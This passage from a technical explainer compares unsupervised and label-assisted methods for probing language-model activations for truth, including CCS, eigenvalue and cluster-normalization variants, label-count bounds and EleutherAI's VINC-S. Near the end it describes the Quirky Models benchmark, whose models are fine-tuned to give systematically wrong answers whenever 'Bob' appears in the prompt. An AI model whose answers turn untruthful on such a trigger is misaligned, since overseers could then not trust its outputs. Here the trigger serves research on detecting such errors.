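Gradient descent is not the only way to search for contrast. Schouten and Bloem replace it with a calculation that needs no starting values, based on the sum of products (w·x⁺)(w·x⁻) introduced earlier. They collect these products in a matrix:

M = −Σ (x⁺x⁻ᵀ + x⁻x⁺ᵀ)

where the sum runs over all pairs and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. For any direction w of length one, wᵀMw is −2 times the sum of the products, so it is large when the halves of each pair lie far from zero on opposite sides. The direction that maximizes it is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, meaning the vector that M stretches the most without turning it.

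CRC-TPC instead maximizes the variance of the differences x⁺ − x⁻. Suppose that along one direction the halves of each pair are always at +1 and −1, in either order, while along another they vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 2. The variance of the differences is 4 along the first direction and 8 along the second, so CRC-TPC selects the second, which is only noise. The eigenvalue method gives the first direction a score of 2 per pair and the second a score of about zero.

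The table gives percentage accuracies on Llama-2-7b, with activations read at either the answer or the full stop after it. The CCS column lists the lowest, median and highest accuracy over 30 random starts.

| Dataset and position | CCS | CRC-TPC | Eigenvalue method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons, full stop | 92, 92, 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Cities, full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92, 93, 93 | 53 | 93 |
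| SNLI, answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 |
| COPA, answer | 51, 55, 68 | 54 | 53 |
| RTE, answer | 46, 50, 61 | 49 | 50 |

On the first three rows, CRC-TPC chose a direction of high variance that had little to do with truth. For the number comparisons, truth appeared only in its fourth component, which had an accuracy of 94%. The eigenvalue method avoided this mistake. On the last three rows, where CCS depended on its starting point, the new method removed that dependence but not the errors. (RTE, like SNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another.)

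The eigenvalue method can't separate truth from a more salient feature that also takes opposite values in the two halves. If such a feature puts the halves at +2 and −2, its score is 8 per pair, four times that of truth in the example above. Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing the contrast along each direction by the variance along it, so that a weak but consistent feature can score as highly as a strong one. This version did about as well on most datasets, but it still reached only 52% on COPA. Correcting for salience therefore keeps a feature from scoring higher just because it is strong, but it doesn't make truth score higher than other consistent features.

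The COPA result shows how this happens in unaltered data. The first direction followed the pleasantness of events, and the second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy. COPA's wrong answers are often unpleasant. After "I finished a page of the book", the options are that the speaker ripped out the next page, which was at 3.06 along the first direction, or turned to it, which was at −3.49. After "I pushed the gas pedal", the options are that the car accelerated, at 0.04, or that its door opened, at 0.33. Neither of these events is unpleasant, and the direction barely separated them even though one is obviously more plausible.

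Sometimes the unpleasant option is right. If a man cuts into a long line, confronting him is a more plausible reaction than smiling at him, though smiling is more pleasant. With enough such cases, choosing answers by a pleasantness direction is no more accurate than guessing.

The eigenvalues can help identify, without labels, datasets where CCS may be unreliable. In datasets where CCS was reliable, the first eigenvalue was usually much larger than the rest. When the eigenvalues were closer in size, the results tended to depend on the starting point. The eigenvalues show whether the pairs differ mainly in one feature, but not which feature it is. If the difference between "Banana" and "Shed" dominated a dataset, the first eigenvalue would presumably also be much larger than the rest.

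### Salient features in ordinary data

The COPA case is one of several in which CCS failed without a planted distraction. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and Azaria and Mitchell's (2023) supervised probe, and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. In several settings CCS did not learn to separate true from false sentences, and some of its probes followed features uncorrelated with truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth, a conclusion Farquhar and colleagues later proved for the CCS loss.

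Canavan and colleagues studied the effect of salience more systematically with Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to each school mathematics problem and changed one of the two, chosen at random. When the prompt indicated that a character agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the grammatical tense mostly by less than 2. They attribute the differences to salience, which seems likely, but they inferred each feature's salience from how much it lowered accuracy.

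Another test used LIAR, a collection of political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Every method's answers matched the labels for political leaning better than those for accuracy when the prompt was about political leaning, and almost all still did when the prompt was about accuracy. The exceptions were methods that combine many principal components instead of relying on the first. The search is probably not the only cause of this failure, because an 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information needed to judge many of these claims.

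On a dataset of online comments, the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit, which the model could presumably judge from the text. Nearly all the methods still followed toxicity about as much as sexual explicitness, or more. So asking about a feature in the prompt is not enough to make it the most salient one.

If some questions have no true answer, the search may find a feature other than truth. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements and hoped the methods would give the value judgements intermediate scores. But the scores were often as confident for politics as for mathematics. They explain in their online summary that some of the unsupervised methods had learned to distinguish the two kinds of question.

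### Removing distractions without labels

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* proposes a remedy that keeps the search unsupervised. Instead of centring the whole dataset at once, cluster normalization centres groups of similar questions separately:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair.
2. Group the questions whose averages lie close together. The algorithm used, HDBSCAN, chooses the number of groups itself.
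3. Centre and rescale the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts within each group.
4. Train CCS or CRC-TPC on the result.

Suppose the combination of answer and extra word adds +3 to a "positive" text ending in "Banana" and −3 to one ending in "Shed". These values average to zero over all the "positive" texts, so ordinary centring leaves them unchanged. But if the Banana questions are centred separately, every "positive" text in that group has the same +3, and subtracting the mean of those texts removes it. The truth feature remains if "positive" is the right answer for about half of the group.

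The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B, with 50 runs per method. They trained on 70% of the questions and evaluated on the rest. For evaluation they used ordinary centring, because a useful probe should also work on questions outside the groups. The table gives average percentage accuracy on film reviews.

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary centring | Cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
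| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | CRC-TPC | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CRC-TPC | 68 | 69 | 85 |

These gains are large for a method that uses no labels, except the gain for CRC-TPC with Alice's opinion. They also held for most of the other five models, although on Phi-2 cluster normalization made the probes more affected by Alice's opinion. The supervised probe remained well ahead in both experiments, so the unsupervised search still missed much of the information a linear probe could extract.

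In the experiment with Alice, the CCS probes on Mistral-7B averaged 56% accuracy on sentiment before the repair, but only a few of them followed her opinion. A distraction can evidently keep the search from finding the intended feature even when most probes don't follow the distraction.

Cluster normalization assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. The paper reports that this seems to hold in practice but may need more study. The assumption could fail with film reviews. Both halves of a pair contain the review, so their average can reveal whether the review is favourable, and that determines whether "positive" is the right answer. If the algorithm grouped the reviews by sentiment, "positive" would be right throughout one group and wrong throughout the other. Centring would then remove truth just as it removes "Banana" and "Shed". The method works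 when the distraction determines the groups, which is hard to check without labels.

Very small groups are also risky. The experiments allowed groups as small as five questions. If each answer is equally likely to be "Yes" or "No", centring a group of five removes a fifth of the truth variance on average. In about one in 16 of these groups, all five answers are the same, and centring removes all of the truth variance.

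Centring each group can leave some distracting features in place even when the groups are chosen correctly. A model may represent truth along a direction that reverses between the Banana questions and the Shed questions, like the polarity direction t_P for affirmative and negated statements. This direction separates true from false within each group, so centring does not remove it. A probe that finds it will be right about one group and wrong about the other.

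Cluster normalization barely changed the effect of prompt wording on CommonClaim, where there was no separate distraction to remove. CCS's score fell from 66% to 65% with the default prompt and stayed at 76% with the professor prompt, while CRC-TPC's scores did not change. The researchers conclude that their method does not distinguish a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. Canavan and colleagues later tried cluster normalization on some of their own datasets, and the results did not change their view of how hard these problems are.

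## How many labels it takes to rule out a wrong feature

A trusted label for a question rules out any feature that answers that question incorrectly. The number of labels needed depends a little on how many features the search could have found, and much more on how often those features agree with the truth. If the search could have returned any labelling, a label for one question gives no information about the others.

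### Labels without a shortlist

If the probe is unrestricted, N questions have 2^N zero-loss labellings. Each trusted label excludes half of those that remain, so k labels leave 2^(N−k). In the earlier example with four questions and 16 labellings, learning that cats are mammals leaves eight. Four of these place Paris in Italy and four do not, the same even split as before. Likewise, labelling 100 of 600 questions fixes the answers to those 100 but does not constrain the other 500.

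If the activations are wide, a linear probe can still fit almost any labelling, so requiring the probe to be linear changes little. When there are many more questions than dimensions, labels begin to constrain the probe, but the number needed grows with the width. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) studies a learner that chooses which examples to label and looks for a linear separator through the origin, which is equivalent to a probe without the constant b. One of its upper bounds is proportional to n·log(n/ρ), where n is the number of dimensions and ρ is an angle that depends on how closely the examples cluster around possible dividing planes. For a width of 4,096, the factor n alone is in the thousands.

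Probes trained on far fewer labels often still work on new questions, because training favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. This preference effectively narrows the huge set of possible labellings to a small one.

### Random labels and a finite list

Suppose the search has produced a list of M candidates, exactly one of which is right. The list counts the two orientations of a probe separately. The agreement rate of a wrong candidate is the share of questions on which it gives the same answer as the truth, and a is the highest such rate on the list. A wrong candidate survives one random label with probability at most a, and k random labels with probability at most aᵏ. The chance that at least one of them survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most

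M·aᵏ

Keeping this risk below δ requires ln(M/δ)/ln(1/a) labels, rounded up. With M = 64 candidates, δ = 0.05 and a = 0.5, the formula gives 7.15/0.69 ≈ 10.3, so 11 labels are needed.

| Highest agreement rate | Labels for 64 candidates | Labels for a million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 25 |
| 90% | 68 | 160 |
| 99% | 712 | 1,673 |
| 100% | no number is enough | no number is enough |

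A list of candidate features more than 15,000 times as long needs only about 2.3 times as many labels. The number of truth-like features in a model, on which Burns disagrees with Farquhar and colleagues, therefore matters less than how often those features agree with the truth. An unrelated feature such as Banana-or-Shed agrees with the truth about half of the time, so a handful of labels is enough to rule it out. Ruling out a set of beliefs that is wrong about one question in a hundred can take hundreds of labels.

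The calculation requires the labelled questions to be a random sample of the questions that matter. The list of candidates must also be fixed before anyone looks at the labels, because otherwise someone could add a candidate made to fit them. The calculation does not depend on how the candidates are related to each other.

A wrong candidate with a 99% agreement rate does little harm on questions like the labelled ones, since it gets only 1% of them wrong. But it may do much worse on other questions, such as those too hard for people to label.

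### When the truth probe makes mistakes

The calculation above assumes that we reject a candidate after one wrong answer. Real truth probes are not perfect, so this rule would often reject the correct candidate. A probe with 85% accuracy has only a 17% chance of getting all 11 labelled questions right.

Instead, one can keep the candidate that gets the most labelled questions right. Suppose the truth probe is 85% accurate and no other candidate is more than 75% accurate. The choice is correct if the truth probe scores above 80% on the labelled questions and every other candidate scores below 80%. By Hoeffding's inequality, each of these M conditions fails with probability at most exp(−2k(gap/2)²), where the gap is 0.10. It is therefore enough to have

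k = 2·ln(M/δ)/gap²

labels. For 64 candidates and a 5% risk, this is about 1,400, roughly 20 times the 68 labels that a perfect truth probe needs when its closest rival is 90% accurate.

This bound is pessimistic because it ignores which questions the candidates get wrong. If their errors are independent, a bell-curve approximation gives a little over 300 labels. If the truth probe is wrong only on questions that the other candidate also gets wrong, it is right on every question where the two disagree. They disagree on 10% of the questions, and 68 labels are again enough.

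Real gaps vary widely. Schouten and Bloem measured the accuracy of the first five principal components of the differences x⁺ − x⁻ in Llama-2-7b, on nine datasets and at two token positions. In seven of the 18 cases, a later component was more accurate than the first, which CRC-TPC uses. With labels, one could choose among ten candidates, the five components in both orientations. The last column of the table gives the bound above for the gap between the best and second-best components, with a 5% risk.

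| Dataset and position | First component | Best of five | Second-best of five | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, full stop | 51% | 97% | 59% | 74 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 53% | 92% | 54% | 74 |
| Number comparisons, full stop | 56% | 94% | 56% | 74 |
| COPA, answer | 54% | 71% | 60% | 876 |
| RTE, answer | 49% | 68% | 60% | 1,656 |

In the first three rows, a few dozen labels turn a useless result into a good one. In the last two rows, the best component is hard to identify and not very accurate even when found. Labels only help us choose among the components on the list, so a better probe would have to come from a different search.

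### Choosing which questions to label

Random labels are inefficient because many of them go to questions that all the remaining candidates answer alike. One can find the questions on which they disagree without any labels, by running every candidate on the unlabelled questions and comparing the answers. If two candidates agree on 99% of questions, labelling one question chosen from those on which they disagree is enough to separate them, whereas it takes 299 random labels to have a 95% chance of including such a question.

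If some question always splits the remaining candidates evenly, each label halves the list, so six labels reduce 64 candidates to one. That one is certain to be the right candidate if the right candidate never errs. No method can guarantee this with five labels, because five yes-no answers distinguish at most 32 cases.

There may be no question that splits the candidates evenly. Suppose each of the 63 wrong candidates differs from the truth on its own separate 1% of the questions. Each chosen label then removes only one candidate, so removing all of them takes 63 labels. This is the worst case as long as people can label a question on which two remaining candidates disagree, because each such label removes at least one candidate. It is still far fewer than the 712 random labels in the table.

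Halving works badly if the truth probe makes mistakes, because a single mistake eliminates it. A truth probe with 85% accuracy has a 38% chance of answering all six questions correctly, and questions chosen for disagreement are harder for it than average. If a probe with 85% accuracy and one with 75% accuracy make independent errors, they disagree on 32.5% of questions, and the better probe is right on only 65% of those. Choosing questions on which the probes disagree still saves labels. Identifying the better probe with a 5% risk of error takes about 27 labels on such questions, or about 85 on random ones.

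Labels chosen this way come only from contested questions, so they do not measure the winner's overall accuracy. Measuring that takes a separate random sample. If a probe gets all 29 questions in a random sample right, one can be 95% confident that its accuracy is above 90%.

### When unlabelled data leave one natural division

Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, and researchers have studied when the unlabelled data shorten the list of candidates. In the 1990s, Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover analysed examples drawn from a mixture of two distributions, one for each class. They assumed that unlimited unlabelled examples reveal both distributions. Labels are then needed only to determine which distribution belongs to which class, and the risk of getting this wrong falls exponentially with the number of labels. Balcan and Blum (2009), in *A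 Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning*, object that this analysis essentially assumes that the data contain only one natural distinction.

If contrast pairs differed only in truth, CCS would need labels only to settle the orientation. That assumption fails in the experiment with extra words. A plot by Farquhar and colleagues shows Chinchilla's activations for film reviews dividing mainly by whether the extra word was "Banana" or "Shed", and less clearly by sentiment within each group.

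A few labels would still be enough if one could recover all four groups and each had a single right answer. Four groups allow 2⁴ = 16 labellings, and one label from each group identifies the right one. If the groups are equally large, labelling 16 random examples has a 96% chance of covering all four. CCS and CRC-TPC don't allow this because each returns only one split of the examples into two.

### Compatibility with unlabelled data

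Balcan and Blum's framework allows for many possible distinctions. It scores how compatible each hypothesis is with each unlabelled example, from 0 to 1, and defines the hypothesis's unlabelled error as one minus its average score. The symmetric CCS loss fits this definition if each contrast pair counts as one example, because the loss of a pair lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the true labelling is among the hypotheses and has an unlabelled error of zero. Balcan and Blum prove that, given enough unlabelled data,

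(1/ε)·(ln C + ln(2/δ))

random labels are sufficient. With probability 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all the data then has an error of at most ε. Here C is the number of hypotheses with an unlabelled error of at most ε. For C = 64, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 79 labels, close to the 68 above. For all 2^600 labellings of 600 questions, it gives about 4,200 labels, seven times the number of questions.

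A second version of the theorem covers the case where the true labelling has a positive unlabelled error t. The list must then include every hypothesis with an unlabelled error of up to t + 2ε, so the labels have to rule out more hypotheses when the truth probe's loss is higher.

How much unlabelled data help depends on how they connect the examples. Balcan and Blum illustrate this with disjunctions, rules that apply if at least one item from an unknown list is present. For example, suppose an email is spam if it contains any word from such a list, and no email mixes listed and unlisted words. Two words in the same email must then be both on the list or both off it. If the emails connect all the words into five groups, only 2⁵ = 32 lists are possible. But if every email contains just one word, the unlabelled emails rule out no lists. For problems of this kind, Balcan, Berlind and colleagues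 developed an algorithm that further reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which examples to label. CCS resembles the one-word case because its loss never compares one question with another.

### Why two halves of a pair are not two witnesses

In the most favourable case that Balcan and Blum describe, one label can be enough. Each example has two views, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to that page. A classifier is compatible if it gives the same answer from both views. The key assumption is that once the right answer is known, one view provides no further information about the other.

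Take the examples whose right answer is "Yes", and let q be the share that the classifier labels "Yes" from a single view. If the views are independent in this sense and have the same distribution, the classifier gives conflicting answers with probability

2q(1 − q)

This is close to zero only if q is close to 0 or 1. The same is true of the examples whose right answer is "No". A compatible classifier must therefore be close to the truth, be close to its reverse, almost always answer "Yes", or almost always answer "No". If it does not almost always give the same answer, it must be close to the truth or its reverse, and a label can show which.

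The two halves of a contrast pair violate this assumption because they share the question and everything that comes with it. With independent views, a Banana-or-Shed classifier would have q = 0.5 and contradict itself half the time. In CCS, both halves end in the same word, so it never contradicts itself. Choosing the extra word separately for each half would expose this feature, but not one that tracks a character's opinion or a common misconception about the question, since both halves must still ask the same thing.

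Balcan and Blum note that even in the favourable case, if full compatibility is hoped for but not guaranteed, checking the result takes about 1/ε more labels, where ε is the error. For an error of 10%, that is roughly ten more labels.

Ben-David, Lu and Pál, in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, show how much these results depend on assumptions about the labels. They suppose that the learner has the exact distribution of unlabelled examples but no information about how labels relate to it. For smooth distributions and simple classifiers on a line, such as thresholds, having the distribution reduces the number of labels needed by no more than a constant factor, such as 2. Under the much stronger assumption that all examples in a dense cluster share a label, the reduction is at most a factor of d, the number of dimensions, which could be large for activations with thousands of dimensions.

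Ben-David and colleagues also prove that more labels can't always make up for a bad compatibility rule. If some hypothesis in the original class has no close match among the compatible hypotheses, then for some true labelling the learner's error is at least ε, however many labels it gets. In CCS, this happens if the shortlist contains no good truth probe, and more labels then only make it clearer that every candidate is bad.

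### A few checked answers among unreliable ones

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) treats producing the shortlist as a task in its own right. A fraction α of the data comes from the source of interest, and the rest can be arbitrary or chosen by an adversary. If α is one half, the bad data may be a shifted copy of the good data. No algorithm can then tell which half is real, but an algorithm can return one answer for each half.

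With a smaller α, the algorithm may need to return a longer list, but in many problems it can still guarantee that at least one answer is accurate. Charikar and colleagues expect about log m verified data points to be enough to choose from m answers, the same logarithm as in the calculation with random labels. They point out that untrusted data cannot reduce the need for trusted data without some assumption about the untrusted data. CCS has no counterpart to α, because nothing guarantees that a particular share of the variation in the activations comes from truth. It also normally keeps only the run with the lowest loss and discards the other candidates.

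*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) applies this approach to a large set of yes-no items. Many reviewers each rate a random selection of r items. A share α of the reviewers are reliable, while the others may collude to mislead. If the reliable reviewers make no mistakes and α is greater than 1/2ʳ, the number of verified answers needed to recover nearly all the others doesn't grow with the number of items. With ten ratings per reviewer, slightly more than one reliable reviewer in 1,024 is enough, though the method needs an enormous number of reviewers.

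It works because the reviews rule out some combinations of answers. Any r items have 2ʳ possible combinations, and the true one must appear in more than 1/2ʳ of the relevant reviews. At least one other combination must then appear in less than 1/2ʳ of them, so it cannot be true. Meister and Valiant prove that the labellings which satisfy these restrictions for every group of r items fall into a limited number of clusters of similar labellings. In the simplest case, the reviews show that every pair of items has the same answer. The items are then either all true or all false, and one verified answer shows which.

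The CCS loss allows any combination of answers to different questions, so it does not meet this condition. Adding rules of logic would help only with related questions.

### The same problem with images

Farquhar and colleagues compare their theorems with an earlier result about images. A disentangled representation describes an image by a list of numbers, each tracking one factor, such as shape, colour or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can identify such a representation from unlabelled images without assumptions about both the model and the data.

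The proof constructs a second set of factors that produces the same distribution of images but mixes all the original factors. For example, let z₁ and z₂ be two independent numbers that both follow the standard bell curve. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve, but each depends on both of the original numbers. The distribution of images is the same either way, so an unsupervised method cannot determine which pair is the real one. The second CCS theorem uses a similar construction to turn a probe into one that gives different answers at the same loss.

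Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels.

Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) found that a few labels changed this in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, a study of more than 52,000 models. In one part, they trained groups of 36 models without labels, using six settings and six seeds in each group. They then scored the models on 100 or 1,000 labelled images and compared these scores with results on 10,000 separate test images. With two of the three scoring methods, 100 labelled images were enough to identify good models, which was between 0.01% and 0.5% of the images across the four datasets. Replacing each factor's label with a random value 10%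 of the time made little difference.

The earlier impossibility result no longer applies because the labels directly give the values of the factors. These labels also contain more information than true-or-false labels, which provide at most one bit each. In one dataset, the car-type factor has 183 possible values, so its label can provide up to 7.5 bits.

Selecting by labels also worked because the groups already contained good models, but CCS runs do not always include a good probe. In the experiment with extra words on Chinchilla, labels could have picked out a good run on DBpedia but not on the film reviews. If the good DBpedia runs had been perfect and the rest of the 50 runs had been right half the time, 11 random labels would have been enough to separate them with a 5% risk of error, even counting both orientations of every probe.

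## Ways of adding labels to the search, and what they gained

Trusted labels can orient a probe after training, help choose among several probes, or become part of the training objective. Labels in the objective can in principle repair all three failures, but a probe can also fit them without tracking truth.

### Orienting a finished probe

The simplest procedure, described earlier, reverses a finished CCS probe if it gets most of the labelled questions wrong. Laurito and colleagues' CCS-Lib handles the unknown orientation slightly more flexibly, using Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's raw score by one number and adds another before the sigmoid. A negative multiplier reverses the probe's answers. If one fits both numbers to labels, the added number can also correct a threshold that an unbalanced training set has misplaced.

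Using labels to choose the probe's orientation repairs only a reversed probe. If the search has returned a probe for another feature, flipping it doesn't help, though the labels can reveal the problem because the probe gets about half of them right in either orientation.

### Choosing among several probes

One could run CCS ten times and keep the run that gets the most labelled questions right, rather than the one with the lowest loss. In the earlier two-feature model, where the extra words are twice as strong as truth, each run has a 30% chance of finding truth, so ten runs include at least one truth probe 97% of the time. Choosing by lowest loss would almost never select a truth probe, but choosing by accuracy on a few labelled questions usually would. If the extra words are ten times as strong as truth, the chance that at least one of the ten runs finds truth falls to 48%.

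Using labels to choose among restarts helps only if the runs reach different solutions. When Farquhar and colleagues added Alice's opinion to the film reviews, the CCS runs on Chinchilla did not split into groups, so there would have been little to choose between. Principal components are at right angles to one another, as are eigenvectors, which guarantees some variety. On COPA, for instance, labels could have been used to choose the second eigenvector over the first.

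The same labels can help choose the layer, the token position and settings such as the λ of Fry and colleagues. Each choice adds candidates. Ten runs, 32 layers, two token positions and two orientations give 1,280 candidates. If the wrong candidates agree with the truth half of the time and the right one makes no mistakes, 15 random labels keep the risk of a wrong choice below 5%, only four more than 64 candidates would need.

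Choosing among probes can repair all three failures, as long as the list contains a good probe.

### Putting labels into the training objective

If no candidate is good, the labels have to change the search itself. One way is to add a supervised loss to the CCS loss:

CCS loss on all pairs + weight × average of −ln q on the labelled pairs

Here q is again the probability of the right answer. Canavan and colleagues tested a version of this in 2026, with labels from an easier task. The supervised loss penalizes constant probabilities and, if the labels include both "Yes" and "No", constant answers. It also penalizes reversed probes and probes for other features, but a probe for another feature can avoid the penalty by making exceptions for the labelled questions.

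An example shows when these exceptions are the easier solution. Suppose a distracting feature puts the two halves of each pair at +2 and −2, while truth puts them at +1 and −1. Each question also has its own direction, along which its two halves lie at +6.4 and −6.4 and all other questions lie at zero. (6.4 is the length of a vector of 4,096 numbers that are each about 0.1 in size.) The probe should put every text at least 1 away from zero, which makes its answers confident, and the labelled texts on the correct side.

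A truth probe needs a θ of length 1 to do this. A probe for the distracting feature needs only 0.5, but it is wrong on some number m of the labelled questions. Correcting one of them means moving its true half from −1 to +1, which takes a weight of 2/6.4, or about 0.31, along that question's own direction. The corrected probe has a length of

√(0.25 + 0.098m)

This is less than 1 for up to seven corrections, so the shortest probe that meets every requirement answers the labelled questions correctly and follows the distracting feature on all the others. From eight corrections on, the truth probe is shorter. If the distracting feature agrees with the truth half the time, it takes about 16 random labels to get eight corrections.

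The length matters because gradient descent tends to find short solutions first. Increasing the weight on the supervised loss would not help much, because the corrected probe already fits the labels. Leaving some labels out of training is better. The corrected probe would get only about half of those right, which would show that it fits only the labels it was trained on.

### VINC-S

In May 2024, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, published VINC-S, a method that combines labels with the unsupervised search in a single calculation. The name stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. An earlier version without supervision, VINC, is the default method in CCS-Lib.

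VINC-S starts from CRC-TPC, which rewards both variance within each half of the pairs and negative covariance between the halves. VINC-S gives these two parts separate weights and adds two new terms. It needs several paraphrases of every question and averages the activations over them, separately for the "Yes" and the "No" texts. Call these averages x̄⁺ and x̄⁻. For a direction w of length one, the terms are:

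| Term | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Var(w·x̄⁺) + Var(w·x̄⁻) | α |
| Paraphrase invariance | minus the average variance of w·x among paraphrases of the same text | β |
| Negation consistency | −2 Cov(w·x̄⁺, w·x̄⁻) | γ |
| Supervision | variance between the average labelled true text and the average labelled false text, measured along w | η |

(EleutherAI writes the last weight as σ, which already stands for the sigmoid here.) The invariance term is based on the idea that a consistent person gives a statement the same probability however it is phrased. The supervision term favours directions along which texts labelled true and texts labelled false are far apart on average.

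Each term has the form wᵀBw for some matrix B that can be computed from the activations. The weighted sum therefore has the form wᵀAw, where A is the weighted sum of the four matrices. To maximize it while keeping the length of w at one, set the derivative of

wᵀAw − λ(wᵀw − 1)

to zero. This gives Aw = λw, so w must be an eigenvector of A. Its score is wᵀAw = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A can have negative eigenvalues, and the one to choose is the most positive, even if a negative one is larger in size.

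As with CRC-TPC, the orientation is undetermined, even with the supervision term, because swapping the two averages doesn't change the variance. EleutherAI therefore used labelled examples a second time, to pick the orientation with the higher AUROC.

Two simpler methods are special cases of VINC-S. With equal weights on variance and negation consistency and no other terms, VINC-S becomes CRC-TPC applied to the averages. With only the supervision term, w points from the average false text to the average true text, which is called the difference in means.

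### How much supervision it takes for truth to win

This example uses the same two features as before, without the directions for individual questions. The distracting feature has a variance of 4 and truth has a variance of 1. If the unsupervised terms together score each direction by its variance, then without labels the distracting feature scores 4 and truth scores 1.

Suppose we add labelled questions on which the distracting feature agrees with the truth exactly half of the time. Along the truth direction, the true texts average +1 and the false texts −1, so the variance between the averages is 1. Along the distracting direction, both averages are zero. The distracting direction scores 4 and the truth direction scores 1 + η, where η is the weight on supervision, so the truth direction scores higher if η is above 3.

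With only a few labels, the distracting feature will usually agree with the truth somewhat more or less than half of the time. If it agrees on a share a of the labelled questions, let c = |2a − 1|. The average true text then also lies a distance of 2c from zero along the distracting direction. The matrix A has 4 + 4ηc² and 1 + η on its diagonal and, up to sign, 2ηc in the other two places. Its top eigenvector mixes the two features, and its answers follow truth only if

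η > 3 / ((1 − 4c)(1 + c))

This threshold grows without limit as c approaches 1/4. If the distracting feature agrees with the truth on at least 62.5% of the labelled questions, or on at most 37.5%, no weight is large enough. The line between the two averages then points so far towards the distracting feature that following it exactly still gives the wrong answers. The table shows the results with ten randomly chosen questions.

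| Questions on which the distracting feature agrees with the truth | Chance of this | Weight at which truth wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 or 6 of 10 | 41% | 12.5 |
| 3 or fewer, or 7 or more | 34% | none |

With 100 labels, the chance that no weight is large enough falls to about 1%. But ten labels would be enough to choose between the two directions if both were on a list of candidates. That choice could fail only if the distracting feature agreed with the truth on all ten questions or on none, which happens 0.2% of the time. So when the list contains a good probe, choosing from it can take far fewer labels than adding a supervision term of this kind.

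Paraphrases can weaken some distracting features without labels. Suppose each question has four paraphrases, and each paraphrase gets its own random choice of "Banana" or "Shed". Averaging over the paraphrases reduces the variance of the distracting feature from 4 to 1, which equals the variance of the truth feature. With any positive weight on the invariance term, the search then selects truth over the distracting feature. This doesn't work for a feature that stays the same under rephrasing, such as agreement with a common misconception.

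### A test with models trained to make errors

EleutherAI tested VINC-S on the Quirky Models benchmark from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark's language models were fine-tuned to answer truthfully when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". The latest version covers 12 datasets. In the most demanding test, researchers train a probe on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt and evaluate it on hard questions with "Bob". This imitates a situation where people can check only easy answers and the model's output is wrong on the hard questions.

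The main measure is the share of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts that a probe recovers. Logistic regression on contrast pairs, a supervised method, did best in the benchmark's original experiments. It recovered 89% of the gap on Bob's questions overall and 75% when they were also harder than the training questions. CCS recovered 54% on the harder questions, but only 15% when trained on all the data.

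The difference between the two CCS results suggests that choosing the training questions is a form of supervision. Someone who trains CCS only on Alice's easy questions already knows where the model is truthful and where truth is likely to be salient. When CCS is trained on all the data, Bob's answers are presumably another feature that the search can find. The supervised result shows that a probe for truth can carry over from easy to hard questions. It doesn't show that a few labels are enough to find one, since Mallen and colleagues used up to 4,000 training examples.

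EleutherAI tested the same transfer from easy Alice questions to hard Bob questions. Before fitting VINC-S, the team removed any information that a linear probe could use to tell "Yes" texts from "No" texts or one paraphrase template from another. To score a question, they took the difference between its two halves and averaged it over the paraphrases. They then tried many combinations of the four weights.

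At the earliest layer where a probe came close to its best result on the training task, the weights hardly mattered as long as the variance term was included. The differences were clearer when the team averaged the results over all layers. With a standardized form of the paraphrases, the results were:

| Method | AUROC on hard Bob questions |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference in means (supervision only) | 0.63 |
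| CRC-TPC (variance and negation consistency) | 0.611 |

All the settings that included variance and left out negation consistency tied for the top result. Adding supervision to the variance term therefore gained little or nothing here, though labels were still needed to set the orientation. Paraphrase invariance may have helped slightly. The gain over the difference in means is only 0.018, and it's probably slightly overstated because the team identified the best settings from their results on Bob's questions, for which a user would have no labels.

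Negation consistency, the idea CCS is based on, was harmful across all layers. One possible reason is that the scoring already subtracts one half of each pair from the other, which enforces much of the consistency. The benchmark may also put contrast pairs at a disadvantage, because the models were fine-tuned at the last token of the prompt, while the probes use activations at the answer that follows, a position outside the fine-tuning data.

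EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful" because it gave no evidence that any of the methods generalizes predictably better than the others. The experiments did not vary the number of labels, so the unsupervised terms might help more when labels are scarce.

### What the search adds to a probe trained on the same labels

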